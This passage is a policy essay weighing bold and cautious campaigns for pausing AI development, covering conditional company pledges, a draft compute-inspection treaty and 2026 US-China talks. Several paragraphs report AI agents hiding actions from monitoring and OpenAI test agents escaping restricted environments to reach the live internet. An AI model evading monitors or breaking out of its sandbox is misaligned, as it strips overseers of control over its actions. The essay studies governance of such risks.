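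This amounts to claiming that the bold campaign has a much higher p₁, which is plausible. The sponsors in New Mexico would have achieved nothing if they had accepted that their bill had no chance of passing. But Shulman thinks campaigners should demand an international agreement, with companies regulated under it. That is no smaller a demand than an American pause, and campaigners can make it just as loudly. The bold campaign differs in being willing to accept a national pause along the way. PauseAI wants an international pause, but someone in the discussion pointed out that its website also calls on individual countries to act now.

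In 2026, the AI researcher Katja Grace answered people who favour a pause but think it is too early for one. They want the best possible AI to study when development stops, and they worry about using up limited political goodwill too soon. Grace replies that nobody can stop AI development at exactly the right moment, because stopping takes time and the danger grows meanwhile. She also argues that a first pause would make a second easier, because officials would already have the machinery and the public would have seen that a pause is possible. Much of the public dislikes AI but feels powerless to affect it, so a visible success might bring more people into politics.

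Other people in that discussion doubted that practice always helps. One cited Covid restrictions, which taught scientists a great deal but left many people more hostile to such measures. A pause that visibly helped China while the immediate danger was low might similarly make people more hostile to later pauses. One participant thought an early pause was about as likely to reduce the chance of a later one as to increase it.

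Her critics also noted that the "limited supply" may be of lead time rather than goodwill. A country that pauses alone can stop only for about as long as its lead lasts, and any months it uses now won't be available later. This limit doesn't apply to a pause that everyone joins, so Grace's argument is stronger for an international pause than for a national one. Negotiating an international pause could take years, which is a good reason to start early.

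How quickly a government could act is also uncertain. Some participants thought the US government could order the few leading American companies to stop within days if officials were frightened enough, and settle the details later. But a company might already have built a dangerous system by then, and China would need time to judge whether the warning was genuine. Relying on this plan means assuming that a warning will come early enough and that the halt will cover research inside companies as well as public releases.

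Leicht claims that his argument should convince even people who care only about preventing a catastrophe, but it depends more on his optimism than this suggests. He thinks AI development is on a fortunate path because shortages of computing power keep progress gradual, several private companies compete at the frontier, and democracies control most of the supply chain. He would rather build on this with transparency rules and whistleblower protections first, then independent audits, then narrow regulations for any problems the audits reveal.

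Someone who shares that view might put f₀ at 80%, and should demand at least a 55% chance of a deal before backing the bold campaign. Someone who puts f₀ at 10% could accept a chance between 12% and 20%. To persuade the second person, Leicht has to show that the campaign would barely raise the chance of a deal. His points about election-year politics support that, but they are predictions about Congress, and one of his earlier predictions about Congress already looks wrong.

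### Making failure cost less

Campaigners can improve the odds of a good future by making failure less harmful, even if a deal becomes no more likely. For example, they can write a national pause so that it takes effect only when other specified countries adopt the same limits. In the example with four results, if such a clause turned two-thirds of the one-country pauses into plain political defeats, the bold campaign's chance of a good future would rise from 62.6% to 64.4%, enough to beat the cautious campaign.

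Elmore might object that the condition would make the message less clear, which is a real drawback. But each percentage point of probability that moves from a lasting deal to political defeat lowers the total by 0.32 points, so the condition is worth including unless it reduces the chance of a deal by more than about 5.6 points. Leicht raises the harder problem that politicians in a hurry may remove the condition to get a bill passed.

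Companies can make conditional promises too. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Later that year, it said it expected to slow down or stop temporarily if other leading developers verifiably did the same. The new promise puts the company at less of a disadvantage if its rivals continue development, so it may be easier to keep. But if every company promises to stop when the others do, and none can check whether the others have stopped, they will all continue.

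Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, proposed a partial solution. He called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, companies to coordinate the pace of development, and countries to cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would match that commitment.

Evaluators could do the checking that conditional promises need, but a trial at OpenAI shows how hard the work is. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, found several weaknesses in the company's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training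 after security overhaul* (2026). Inspectors in a rival country's data centres could expect less help than these groups, which OpenAI had invited in.

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have drafted an international agreement that relies heavily on inspection. It would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetical operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. Training some existing models took more operations than the upper limit allows. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about four times as many. People could go on using existing models, and inspectors would watch the chips to make sure nobody was secretly training new ones.

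Frontier training needs thousands of expensive chips, and only a few companies can make them. Governments would track new chips from the factory and search for existing ones using sales records, electricity use, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used AI chip, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

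The draft would also restrict research. Scher and colleagues say this is normally a bad idea, but they think it is necessary here. If algorithms keep improving threefold each year, training a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today will take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, few enough that anyone could do it without approval. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers. To prevent this, the agreement would ban work aimed at more capable general AI while allowing narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned research, so governments could interview them and encourage whistleblowers.

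These measures would make cheating easier to detect, but if the agreement failed, it would still cause some of the loss that Shulman fears. The United States would have given up its technological lead, so it would have no advantage if the agreement collapsed. The chips would still exist, so a country that walked out could start training quickly. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might delay such a country by a decade or more. Scher and colleagues decided against this because it would also take away the safe uses of AI and make the agreement harder to accept.

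Proceeding in stages would reduce the loss further. The proposed sequence starts with transparency and measures that build trust, and adds stricter limits as political support grows. If the later stages never come, little will have been lost. But while governments build trust, chips would keep spreading and become harder to find, and countries might build secret facilities. The eventual agreement may therefore be more likely to break down.

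### What developers and governments did in 2026

In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one of them used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. It resumed on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that during the pause, OpenAI's test agents escaped from their restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. The company fixed the flaws they had used and tightened its network restrictions.

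This is evidence that a developer can stop by itself and use the time well. But 11 days is about 6% of the six-month lead that Scher and colleagues estimated for the United States, so the pause risked very little. OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to resume. Anthropic's delay, which Amodei disclosed in November, was also the company's own choice. Neither case shows what a company would do if stopping meant losing first place.

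In September, the United States and China agreed to hold what Washington calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Before the November summit in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that they had also agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other about serious incidents. These measures resemble the first stage that Scher and colleagues propose, and they would be useful even if no pause followed.

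At the summit, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. According to the Chinese account, the two countries would also cooperate more on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. That same week, the United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, but Trump said the United States opposed any global regulation that could restrain the technology, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports.

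President Trump publicly rejects the idea of a pause, so the chance that a cautious campaign leads to a global one in the next few years is probably well below the 10% assumed earlier. If it is 2% and the other figures stay the same, a bold campaign would have to raise it to about 26.5% to be worth the risk. It is hard to believe any campaign could do that while Trump is in office, unless there is an accident or he changes his mind. He and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Preparing for a later opportunity, by developing inspection methods and drafting conditional laws, doesn't depend on Trump's agreement and would do little harm if the opportunity never came.
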